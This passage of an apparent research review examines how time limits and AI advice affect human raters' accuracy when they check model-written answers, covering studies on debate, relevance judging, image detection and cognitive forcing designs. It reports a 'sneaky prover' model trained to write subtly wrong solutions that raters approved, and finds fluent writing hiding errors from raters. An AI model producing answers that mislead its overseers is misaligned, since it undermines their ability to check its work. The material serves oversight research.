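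The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from the first round had 9 × 5 = 36. One from the third round had Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The multiplication in the third-round solution is correct, so a rater has to go back to the question to find the error. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly found that both people and models have more trouble spotting a missing premise than an inconsistency or a fabrication.

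Raters caught most of the sneaky solutions at first but did worse in later rounds. This evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot with ten raters and a one-minute limit, which Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. The raters saw the rounds in order over about a month, so the decline could come from subtler mistakes in the solutions or from fatigue, although practice should have improved the raters' accuracy. The pilot also tested solutions from a version of the game that rewarded only the verifier's score, which is closer to ordinary RLHF on human approval. The raters' accuracy on those solutions did not change significantly across the rounds.

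### What a longer limit might have shown

Kirchner and colleagues also dropped every problem for which they had only correct or only incorrect solutions, about a third in each round. The results leave out the problems that the model always got wrong, where an approved mistake would do the most harm. The results also combine approvals of wrong solutions with rejections of correct ones, so they don't show whether illegible writing made raters more lenient.

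The most important gap is that no group had more time. Solutions can become harder to judge in 45 seconds because they take longer to read or because they are more misleading, and more time fixes only the first problem. The next table applies the diffusion formula to invented values, chosen so that the error rate at 45 seconds doubles from 9.5% to 19% in both cases.

| Solutions | Accuracy at 45 seconds | Time needed for 90.5% accuracy | Accuracy with no limit |
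|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90.5% | 45 seconds | 98% |
| Slower to read | 81% | about 2 minutes 20 seconds | 98% |
| More misleading | 81% | over 20 minutes | 91% |

A company could restore its raters' accuracy by tripling their time if the solutions were only slower to read, but even 20 minutes would not quite be enough if they were more misleading. The answer-only model's solutions were long and repetitive, which suggests that slower reading explains much of the drop in accuracy, but the experiment can't confirm this.

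In both cases, the time needed to check an answer depends on how the model writes, as well as on the problem and the rater. Training the model can therefore change how accurately raters judge its answers in a given time. A time limit that was generous for last year's model may be too short for this year's, even if the new model is more accurate and nobody trained it to persuade.

### Checking times in newer studies

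People without a time limit often stop after about a minute. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 university students each checked ten solutions to grade-school problems. Students who read ordinary text took an average of 64.7 seconds per solution and judged 73.5% correctly. Those who saw the same reasoning as an interactive diagram took 57.9 seconds and judged 85.6% correctly. They also identified the faulty step more often (85.2% compared with 66.1%).

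Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than any group. These proportions mean that the text readers must have approved between 18% and 29% of the wrong solutions, although they had no time limit. The difference in accuracy between text and diagram was statistically significant, but the difference in time was not. However, the paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy, finding the faulty step and time, presumably by mistake, so its statistics may be unreliable.

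Raters spent longer on harder problems, but still less time than they were allowed. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition-style mathematics problems, with a warning at three minutes and a cut-off at four. Accuracy affected their pay. They averaged 27.2 minutes for 17 items, or about 96 seconds each, including time to rate their own confidence. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's explanation. With about 150 judgments of each kind, that difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped.

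Zhu and colleagues also used AI raters to follow two small models through their training. The models became much more accurate, but the raters' ability to judge their answers from the explanations hardly changed. For one model, the raters got worse at this during a stage of training directly on preferences. The raters accepted some wrong answers to grade-school problems when they saw no explanation. With the explanation, they caught 72% of these before that stage and 60% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent writing hid the errors.

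Rewording the explanations did not consistently help the AI raters, but a new layout helped the students in Zhou's experiment. This may be because an AI rater processes the whole text however badly it is arranged, while a person loses track of the reasoning. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that models' reasoning was too long, repetitive and poorly structured. Layout can make a large difference to people. With the best format in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 7.7% of correct solutions.

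### From word problems to proofs

Advanced proofs take far more time to check and require specialists. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 people with graduate training in mathematics or theoretical computer science spent more than 1,000 hours grading AI-written proofs at university level. Each graded problems in their own field and marked where the errors were. Where possible, two experts graded each problem, and a third settled disagreements.

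Experts still disagree when they work at this pace. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which covers research-level problems, pairs of graders gave the same score on a four-point scale 56.2% of the time and came within one point 89.6% of the time. Some disagreements arose because the second grader didn't know of a theorem the model cited and so marked a valid proof as wrong. More time would fix that mistake if the grader searched the literature, but not if they only reread the proof.

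Unlike Kirchner's raters, judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted. They flagged fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain, though that measures their confidence rather than their accuracy.

People no longer check every line of the proofs behind the newest results. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined assessments of ten advances that OpenAI had published and identified no remaining substantive error in the main results, although human reviewers had not independently reconstructed every informal proof. Much of the support for the results comes from formal versions of the proofs that a computer can check step by step. Legibility matters much less for these versions, because a computer can check an ugly proof as reliably as an elegant one. People still have to confirm that the formal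 statement matches what the mathematicians meant, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

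## How accuracy changed when evaluators had longer

A few experiments varied the time limit, unlike those in the last two sections, and several more recorded how long people took. The one most similar to the RLHF experiment on QuALITY used the same stories but had human writers do the persuading.

### Ninety seconds with a long story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) took stories of about 5,000 words from QuALITY and cut each question to two options, the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories. For each option, a writer wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three short excerpts to support it. Each time a judge chose the option a writer had argued for, the writer earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong.

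The judges were 194 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They read the question and the two options with no time limit, then started a 90-second timer, which made the story appear. In one condition they saw only the story, in another they also saw the excerpts, and in a third they saw the story, the excerpts and the arguments. They earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents for each correct answer.

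Judges who had only the story were right 62.5% to 70.2% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option (guessing would give 50%). Excerpts raised accuracy to 72% to 74%. Judges who also saw the arguments did slightly worse, at 68% to 72%.

Most judges answered before the timer ran out. The median time was 69 seconds with only the story, 54 seconds with excerpts and 57 seconds with excerpts and arguments. Judges who spent longer on average were no more accurate.

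The pay may explain why the judges stopped early. Parrish and colleagues estimated that a worker with 65% accuracy earned $16.40 an hour, or about 14 cents every 30 seconds. If another question was waiting, staying 30 seconds longer made sense only if it raised the chance of the 40-cent bonus by at least 34 percentage points, which few judges can have expected.

### Raising the limit to two minutes

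The researchers had tried other time limits in pilot rounds with a smaller group of judges. The first round had a 60-second limit. Several judges complained that they couldn't read the arguments in time, so in the second round the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for half the questions. In the third, half the questions had a limit of 90 seconds and half had 120.

According to the paper's discussion, the time limit made "virtually no difference", and people were slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90. According to its appendix, accuracy rose very slightly from 60 to 90 seconds, and judges who had only the story gained the most from longer limits. Both accounts could be true if accuracy rose slightly and then fell back, or if the judges with only the story improved while the others didn't. It is plausible that more time helped those judges most, since they had the most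 left to find.

No round used both the 60-second and 120-second limits, so any comparison of the two also mixes the effects of time and practice. By the third round, the judges had answered many more questions, and the writers had seen which of their arguments worked. In the main study, practice alone seems to have raised accuracy by about four points.

Even without this problem, two minutes is very little time for a 5,000-word story. At 250 words a minute, a judge can read 5% of it in one minute and 10% in two. If the answer depends on a single passage, and judges read at random and guess when they haven't found it, the second minute adds 5 points to their chance of finding the passage and 2.5 points to their accuracy. Searching for keywords works better, but people try their best keywords first, so the second minute probably adds less than the first. Judges with arguments had even less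 time for the story, because two arguments and their excerpts could run to about 370 words, which takes roughly 90 seconds to read.

Parrish and colleagues accept that 120 seconds may have been too short, though if it was, they would have expected the effect to vary more between workers. But QuALITY's untimed readers answered nearly all of its questions correctly, so accuracy must start to rise again at some point after two minutes. The level accuracy in the pilots is therefore not evidence that it had reached its maximum.

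### Five minutes and selected judges

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges five minutes and added a second round, in which new writers attacked the original arguments. They hired 32 judges through Upwork and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot.

They chose the limit by timing those 16 in the pilot. The median judge spent 73 seconds on the first arguments and excerpts, and 56 seconds on the counter-arguments. Judges could then open the story, which takes 20 minutes to read, for up to five minutes. Even though they were capable and had been selected, their median time with it was 117 seconds, and only a quarter took longer than 195 seconds.

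In the main task judges could abstain, which at first was worthwhile only if they were less than 60% sure. Judges who saw excerpts without arguments were right on 74.8% of questions, wrong on 17.1%, and abstained on the rest. Of the answers they gave, 81% were correct, compared with 78% for judges who also saw arguments. The judges with arguments were also more often wrong with full confidence, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Each judge then saw the second round of material and had up to five more minutes, but the percentage of answers that were correct barely changed in either group.

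Judges who had longer were 81% accurate, compared with 72% to 74% for judges who had excerpts and 90 seconds. The extra time may explain little of this difference, though, because the judges who had longer had been selected for their accuracy and could skip the questions they found hardest. The experiment used a single time limit, so it can't separate these explanations.

Giving judges an "unsure" option can reduce right answers more than wrong ones. In one study, researchers changed the pay so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Among judges who saw no arguments, abstentions rose from 8% to 23%. Wrong answers fell by about three percentage points, while right answers fell by more than 11.

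### Shorter material under several limits

Search engine researchers, who need people to judge whether documents are relevant to a topic, have studied time limits more systematically. In a master's thesis, *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, Rahbariasl (2018) had 48 people, nearly all of them students, each judge whether 120 newspaper articles were relevant to topics such as black bear attacks and railway accidents. Half of the articles were relevant. Everyone worked under all three time limits, in an order balanced across participants, and saw some articles in full and others as a one-paragraph excerpt.

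| Limit | Average time used | Accuracy | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 9.0 s | 70% | 68% | 30% | 1.12 |
| 30 seconds | 12.3 s | 70% | 64% | 26% | 1.19 |
| 60 seconds | 17.0 s | 72% | 64% | 23% | 1.29 |

Accuracy hardly changed with more time, and the thesis concludes that time limits can speed up judging without lowering its quality. But people with 15 seconds accepted 30% of the irrelevant articles, compared with 23% for people with a minute. This difference in false positives was highly significant, and accuracy alone doesn't show it. The differences in accuracy, discrimination and the share of relevant articles accepted were not significant.

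Most of that increase came from a change in response bias. Under the usual formula for bias, *c* rises from 0.03 at 15 seconds to 0.20 at 60 seconds, so people leaned towards rejecting articles, more strongly when they had longer. The thesis describes them as lenient, but its formula lacks the usual minus sign. In the experiment with headlines by Sultan and colleagues, by contrast, time pressure reduced discrimination but did not change bias.

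Rahbariasl reports an earlier comparison with a similar pattern. Crowd workers took 14.8 seconds per article and people in a laboratory took 27.2 seconds. Their accuracy was almost the same (79% and 81%), but the crowd workers accepted 17% of irrelevant articles and the laboratory group accepted 7%. The groups differed in more than speed, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the thesis's own experiment.

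The 72% accuracy with a 60-second limit isn't necessarily the highest participants could reach. They took 17 seconds on average and overran the limit in only 2% of judgments, so a longer limit would have changed little unless they were also motivated to use the extra time. Accuracy was also measured against gold labels from official assessors, who are known to be inconsistent, and a participant who disagreed with a mistaken label would have been marked wrong however long they took.

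A time limit can improve accuracy. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, found that crowd workers agreed more closely with the official judgments with a time limit than without one, and agreed most closely with 25 to 30 seconds per document. Perhaps a visible countdown keeps people from getting distracted. If so, the limit helps by raising effort, and wouldn't help a rater who is already conscientious.

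*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, which collected 749,828 judgments from 50,444 people about whether images were photographs or AI-generated. The researchers randomly varied how long each image stayed on the screen. Accuracy on AI-generated images was 72% at one second, 77% at five, 80% at ten and 82% at 20. On real photographs it rose from 72% to 77% in the first five seconds and then levelled off. A real photograph has no AI artifacts to find, so looking longer can make a viewer more suspicious but can't prove that the photograph is real.

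Some images fooled most viewers at first but not when they had longer to look. One AI-generated image fooled 73% of viewers at one second but only 30% at 20 seconds. In the drift-diffusion model, the drift evidently changed partway through, as it would if viewers first saw a convincing face and only later noticed that the strings of a tennis racket were slack. Extra time helped most when images showed objects that couldn't work as they should. Accuracy on these images rose by 18 points between one second and unlimited time, compared with 11 points for images with flaws of anatomy or style.

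The share of AI-generated images that most viewers got wrong fell from 43% at one second to 17% at 20 seconds, and was still 17% with no time limit. These shares probably describe only the harder images, because they are difficult to reconcile with an average accuracy of 72%. The remaining mistakes may well reflect the limits of viewers' ability, but viewers with no time limit still chose when to stop looking, so low effort could explain some of them.

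### Long effort and poor results

People do badly on some questions even after a long time. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, had 32 Chinese graduates, most of them full-time data annotators, answer multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers aimed for a limit of 20 minutes per question but let people divide their time flexibly.

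One set of questions came from a college English test that few of the annotators had passed. Each passage had 400 to 450 words, and the annotators spent an average of 18.4 minutes on each question. That was long enough to read the passage several times, even slowly, but they got only 49% right. On reading questions in Chinese, the same group spent 17.8 minutes per question and got 72% right. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but the obvious explanation is that the annotators' English wasn't good enough. On a harder English test, they spent 22.4 minutes per question and got 34% right.

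Wen, Lou and colleagues also measured accuracy when the extra time came from more people. A majority vote of seven people was right on 86% of high-school mathematics questions, compared with 66% for individuals, but took nearly two hours of combined work per question. On the college English test, voting raised accuracy only from 49% to 57%. Voting removes mistakes that differ from person to person, so the annotators probably shared many of their mistakes in English.

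The best-known result of this kind comes from *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled people from other fields spent over half an hour per question on average, with full access to the web, and got about a third right, compared with a quarter for guessing. Specialists in the relevant field got about two-thirds right.

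Neither experiment strictly proves that the errors came from a lack of ability rather than a lack of time, because nobody was made to continue for a day or a week. Anyone who studied the subject for months, though, would count as a different rater. The participants also had to find the answers themselves rather than check someone else's. When the annotators in Wen, Lou and colleagues' experiment could compare two earlier answers to the college English questions, their accuracy rose to 58% and they took slightly less time.

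### Where the gains level off

The next table lists these results with those from earlier sections. Accuracy can't be compared between rows because the questions and the chance of guessing right differ.

| Task | Time | Accuracy | Where gains level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing real photographs (Kamali and colleagues) | 1 s; 5 s | 72%; 77% | About 5 seconds |
| Spotting AI-generated images (Kamali and colleagues) | 1 s; 5 s; 10 s; 20 s | 72%; 77%; 80%; 82% | Slowing by 20 seconds |
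| Judging headlines (Sultan and colleagues) | 6 s; no limit | 70%; 73% | Unknown, only two conditions |
| Judging relevance of articles (Rahbariasl) | 15 s; 30 s; 60 s | 70%; 70%; 72% | Accuracy almost flat, false positives still falling at 60 seconds |
| Two-option questions on a long story (Parrish and colleagues) | 60 s; 90 s; 120 s | About 63–74% at 90 s, little different at the other limits | Flat, but with most of the story unread |
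| The same task, selected judges (Parrish and colleagues) | 5 min | 78–81% of answers given | Unknown, only one limit |
| Four-option questions on a long story (QuALITY) | 45 s; no limit | 48%; 93% (majority of three) | Somewhere after 45 seconds |
| College English test (Wen, Lou and colleagues) | 18 min used | 49% | Unknown, but low after 18 minutes |
| Graduate science outside one's field (GPQA) | Over 30 min used | About 33% | Unknown, but low after 30 minutes |

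People's accuracy levels off within seconds on a photograph, which they can take in almost at once. The evidence on long texts has a large gap, because none of these experiments gave comparable people several time limits between two minutes and an hour. Most of the improvement on QuALITY must happen in that range, which also matters most to a company deciding how long to let raters spend on a long report or a complicated program.

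*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied the time allowed for a longer task. Participants with sufficient time were better at judging relevance, trustworthiness and stance than those with too little. The effect was clear but modest, explaining about 6% of the variation in overall scores that remained after accounting for the other factors in the analysis. Among participants with sufficient time, those who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without one, so using an AI assistant may reduce the benefit of having longer.

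### Why slow judgments can look worse

Ordinary rating records usually include how long each judgment took, but raters spend longer on harder items, so the records alone can't show how extra time affects accuracy. Otherwise, they would be a much cheaper source of evidence.

Suppose a rater spends 30 seconds on each easy answer and gets 85% right, and two minutes on each hard answer and gets 70% right. The slow judgments are 15 points less accurate than the quick ones, even though the extra time may have helped. With only 30 seconds for each hard answer, the rater might have gotten 55% right, in which case the extra 90 seconds raised accuracy by 15 points.

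In Rahbariasl's thesis, longer time limits slightly raised accuracy, but people tended to be less accurate on topics where they spent more time. Across the six topics, average time spent and accuracy had a correlation of about −0.6. People judged railway accidents fastest (10.9 seconds) and most accurately (83%), while they took 14.8 seconds on human smuggling and got 69% right. Six topics are too few for a reliable correlation, and railway accidents account for much of it, but one would expect a negative correlation if people slow down for difficult material.

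The effects can also cancel out. In a 2011 study by Wang that Rahbariasl describes, eight students judged documents for a legal search at speeds from 13 to 83 documents an hour. They took longer on documents that seemed difficult and judged them less accurately, but speed and accuracy had no detectable correlation overall. The correlation was slightly positive on one topic, negative on another, and absent on two.

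Parrish and colleagues compared people's averages, which largely avoids this problem if everyone gets a similar mix of questions. But people differ in skill. A strong reader may find the right passage in 40 seconds, while a weak reader uses all 90 and still has to guess. Even if extra time helped both, the slower reader could be less accurate. The lack of correlation in that study is therefore weak evidence that extra time didn't help.

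Records can also make time look more useful than it is, because careful people tend to be both slower and more accurate. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people judged images at their own pace, taking 7.3 seconds on average, and were right 54% of the time. Quick answers were close to chance, and accuracy rose with viewing time. The paper suggests that people need deliberate inspection to beat chance, which may be right and fits the randomized results of Kamali and colleagues. But the slow answers could also have come from more diligent people or from images with flaws that people stopped to examine.

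Dividing accuracy by time creates another problem, because the result rises when people work faster, even if they are no more accurate. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), people who had to engage with a task before a chatbot unlocked spent 17.4 minutes evaluating passages, compared with 22.2 minutes for people with an ordinary chatbot. The first group also had higher accuracy per minute, but the shorter time alone would raise that measure by 28%. Someone who guessed immediately would score best. A company therefore needs separate figures for accuracy and time.

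Researchers can avoid these problems by assigning time limits at random. Kamali and colleagues did this for each image, so hard images were as likely to appear for one second as for 20. Rahbariasl's balanced design also avoids the problems, and needs fewer people, because each person and each topic is tested under every limit. Statistical adjustments to ordinary records work less well. A researcher can compare judgments of the same item and allow for each rater's usual speed, but can't tell when a normally quick rater slowed down because a particular item was confusing.

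Randomly assigned time limits also let researchers estimate how each extra second people spend affects accuracy, even if people leave much of the allowed time unused. In Rahbariasl's experiment, raising the limit from 15 to 60 seconds led people to spend about eight seconds longer and lowered the share of irrelevant articles they accepted by seven percentage points, or just under one point per extra second. This estimate assumes that the limit affected judgments only by changing how long people spent, but a 15-second countdown may also fluster them. It also covers only times between nine and 17 seconds, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a ten-minute limit.

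## Experiments on AI advice under deadlines and forced delays

People in a hurry can save time by accepting an AI's recommendation, which does no harm if the recommendation is right. Experiments on time pressure and AI advice therefore need to measure how often people accept wrong advice, how often they accept right advice, and how accurate they are overall, but few report all three.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

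In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work with tissue samples, nearly all pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumor cells. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again with an AI model's estimate on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

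To measure reliance, the researchers compared how far each estimate had moved since the first round with how far it still was from the AI's:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

A score of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's. Someone who first said 20%, then saw the AI's estimate of 60% and answered 40%, scores 0.5. The mean score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (*p* = 0.017).

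This score counts any movement as reliance. If the same person had ignored the AI but happened to say 30% the second time, they would have scored 0.25. Hurry could therefore raise the score just by making people's estimates more erratic. A regression that predicts the final estimate from the person's first one and the AI's is less prone to this problem and gave a similar result. With the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the person's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

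Errors did not clearly rise along with reliance. The countdown raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when people worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with the AI, an increase that could easily be chance. The difference between the two increases was not significant either, so the results do not show that the AI protected people from the effects of hurry. The AI round always came second and used the same images, so practice may explain some of the improvement over working alone.

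Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often people first placed a sample on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing, and then switched to the wrong side after following the AI's advice. This happened in 19 of 280 judgments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% in both conditions. Both totals include images on which the AI was right, so people must have accepted more than 7% of its wrong advice.

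In those cases, the final estimates were further from the truth with the countdown (27.8 points compared with 19.4). The researchers conclude that time pressure makes such mistakes worse, though not more frequent. But with only 19 cases in each group and very uneven errors, this gap could well be due to chance.

Correct advice moved people from the wrong side of the threshold to the right side 29 times, while wrong advice did the opposite 38 times. By that measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though it lowered the average error. The paper doesn't break down the 29 cases by time pressure, so it is unclear whether hurried people accepted more correct advice.

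More experienced participants relied on the AI less, with reliance falling by 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale from under five years' experience to over 15. It also fell by 0.03 for each extra point of confidence (out of five) in the unaided estimate, but rose by 0.08 for each extra point of confidence in the final, AI-assisted estimate. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured makes people rely on the AI, but agreeing with the AI could instead make people more confident. Experience can also be a disadvantage, because a specialist who trusts their own judgment may ignore good advice.

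### Puzzles with and without a timer

An earlier experiment gives clearer results on accuracy and acceptance of wrong advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people prescribe medicine to imaginary aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1, a less effective one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, so it would have averaged 0.70 by itself. In the hurried condition, the researchers showed a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien but didn't enforce it.

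In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. When they saw the AI's advice at the start of each puzzle, they followed faulty advice 51% of the time without a timer and 56% with one, not a significant difference. But people who had worked against a timer kept up the pace after it disappeared, so the untimed blocks were partly hurried. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people each worked under only one condition for 20 minutes.

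| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Followed faulty advice, no timer | Followed faulty advice, timer | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – | 86; 44 |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% | 76; 41 |
| Own answer first, then advice | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% | 79; 55 |

When people saw the AI's advice first, the timer made them much more likely to follow faulty advice (*p* = 0.008), but their average score hardly fell. When people worked without the AI, the timer lowered their average score by 0.15. The AI's advice therefore raised scores about twice as much for hurried people as for unhurried ones (0.23 compared with 0.11).

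Accepting faulty advice more often did limited damage because it affected few puzzles. Faulty advice made up 40% of all advice, so an 18-point rise in its acceptance changed the answer to about 7% of all puzzles. If all those answers would otherwise have been perfect, the average score would have fallen by 0.04 to 0.07. It fell by only 0.03, perhaps because some of the faulty advice replaced answers that were no better, or because hurried people also accepted more of the right advice. Swaroop and colleagues don't report how often people followed right advice, so their figures don't show which explanation is right.

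### Hurry before or after the advice

Time pressure doesn't always increase reliance on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which people relied on it more under time pressure and a 2022 study in which they relied on it less. The effect may depend on which part of the decision is rushed. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how long people had to study a problem before giving a first answer and how long they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to reconsider. The effect of the time allowed before the first answer depended on the task.

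These results fit together if hurried people tend to keep whichever answer they had first. A short deadline gives people who have already committed to an answer, right or wrong, less time to be persuaded out of it, and gives people who start from the AI's answer less time to find fault with it. The pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and probably remembered few of them, so they too were in effect starting from the AI's answer. Raters usually read a model's answer before forming their own, which is the situation where hurry is most likely to increase acceptance of wrong answers.

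### Fifteen more seconds

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested in *Deciding Fast and Slow* whether extra time helps people move away from a wrong AI prediction. They trained 47 people to predict whether a student would pass a class, based on details such as absences and past failures. The participants then judged 36 students with help from an AI they had been told was 85% accurate. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in randomly ordered blocks, and could not move on early, so the longer limits were also forced delays.

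For eight of the students, the researchers reversed a correct prediction of medium difficulty, expecting participants to know enough to notice. Participants rejected 48% of these reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The estimated gain was about one percentage point per second, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.8 points.

On the other 28 students, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. The AI was wrong about seven of those students, so even if every disagreement was justified, participants accepted at least four of the seven wrong predictions on average, at both 10 and 25 seconds. Many of the mistakes on reversed predictions were therefore effort-limited. The mistakes on the AI's own errors look more like ability-limited ones, although 25 seconds is too short to be sure.

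Rastogi and colleagues use the result to argue that people should spend their time where the AI is likely to be wrong. They write the accuracy of a person and an AI together as

accuracy = *q* × *R* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *W*)

where *q* is the share of AI predictions that are right, *R* is how often the person accepts right predictions, and *W* is how often they accept wrong ones. Extra time is useful mainly because it lowers *W*, so it is wasted on predictions that are almost certainly right. With a fixed total of time, a company could give people longer on items where the AI reports low confidence and hurry them through the rest.

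The plan works only if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy and people know more than the AI about the items it is unsure of. Otherwise, people would give the least scrutiny to confident wrong answers, which need it most. The plan seems safer for routine predictions than for answers from a model that learned during training to sound certain.

### Hours of programming and half an hour of reading

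Most of these experiments involved choices that took less than a minute. For *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had 40 experienced freelance developers build small web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. A language model examined recordings of their work and estimated how many steps each AI-assisted part would have taken without AI. The offloading score is the share of steps saved, so a project that took 60 steps but would have taken 100 without AI scores 0.40. The average score was 0.45 for developers with one hour and 0.31 for those with four (*p* = 0.018).

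Developers with the short deadline also reused the AI's output with little or no change more often (in 25.6% of their labeled interactions with the tools, compared with 11.9% for those with the long deadline) and rejected it less often (15.6% compared with 22.8%). The share of code that came from AI was also higher with the short deadline (15% compared with 5%), but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

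None of this shows that the hurried developers accepted more mistakes, because the researchers measured how well people understood their code, not whether it was correct. Reusing correct code unchanged is a sensible way to meet a deadline. Across all 40 developers, the correlation between offloading and understanding was weak (−0.15). It strengthened to −0.44 after the researchers set aside a cluster of about 30% of the developers, who had relied heavily on AI and still understood their code. Removing people who don't fit a pattern always strengthens it, so this is poor evidence that offloading harms understanding, though several people in the cluster reported using AI to build features they didn't know how to write.

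*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* varied the time limit and when people could use AI. Its 393 participants read seven documents about a polluted water supply and wrote an essay on whether a town should accept the polluter's offer. They had 10 or 30 minutes, with access to a chatbot during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and references to the documents.

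| Chatbot access | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

The paper describes a reversal in which early access to AI helps people who are short of time and harms people who have plenty, but its evidence doesn't fully support either claim. With 10 minutes, people with early or continuous access did significantly better than those with late access, but not significantly better than those with no chatbot. With 30 minutes, none of the differences between individual groups was significant. The clearest result, in the last column, is that 20 extra minutes helped people who had started on their own far more than those who had started with the chatbot.

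This may be because people without a chatbot used the extra time to add about two arguments to their essays on average, while those who had one from the start added almost none beyond what the chatbot had already told them. The speed-accuracy curve for those who had a chatbot from the start began higher and rose more slowly, though an essay score may not count as accuracy.

The experiment provides little evidence about wrong advice, because the researchers found no case in testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document. But it suggests that giving people more time may help little if they read the AI's answer first.

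### Making people think before they see the advice

If the first answer has so much influence, a company could require people to think before they see the AI's answer. Designers call such requirements "cognitive forcing functions". According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they began in fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

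Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and picked a replacement with a similar flavor. An AI offered suggestions but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. The other three designs encouraged people to think first:

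- *Wait*: a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- *Update*: people gave their own answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- *On demand*: people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The idea of making people wait came from a 2019 study by Park and colleagues, who found that people were better at judging an algorithm's accuracy when it answered slowly.

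When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people accepted its choice 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the think-first designs. They chose the right ingredient 8% and 27% of the time, respectively. People with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the think-first designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

Accuracy across all the meals barely changed, at 56% with the ordinary designs and 57% with the think-first ones. The AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, so these averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to about 67%. The think-first designs made people more skeptical of good advice as well as bad, so a small loss in accuracy on the many meals where the AI was right almost cancelled a large gain on the few where it was wrong.

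The results don't establish that a delay alone is enough. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, but each had too few people to show that waiting worked as well as answering first. In the experiment by Isler and colleagues described earlier, making people wait before answering trick questions did not detectably help. Waiting before seeing the advice might help more, since people can form their own view before the AI influences it, but only the update design requires them to.

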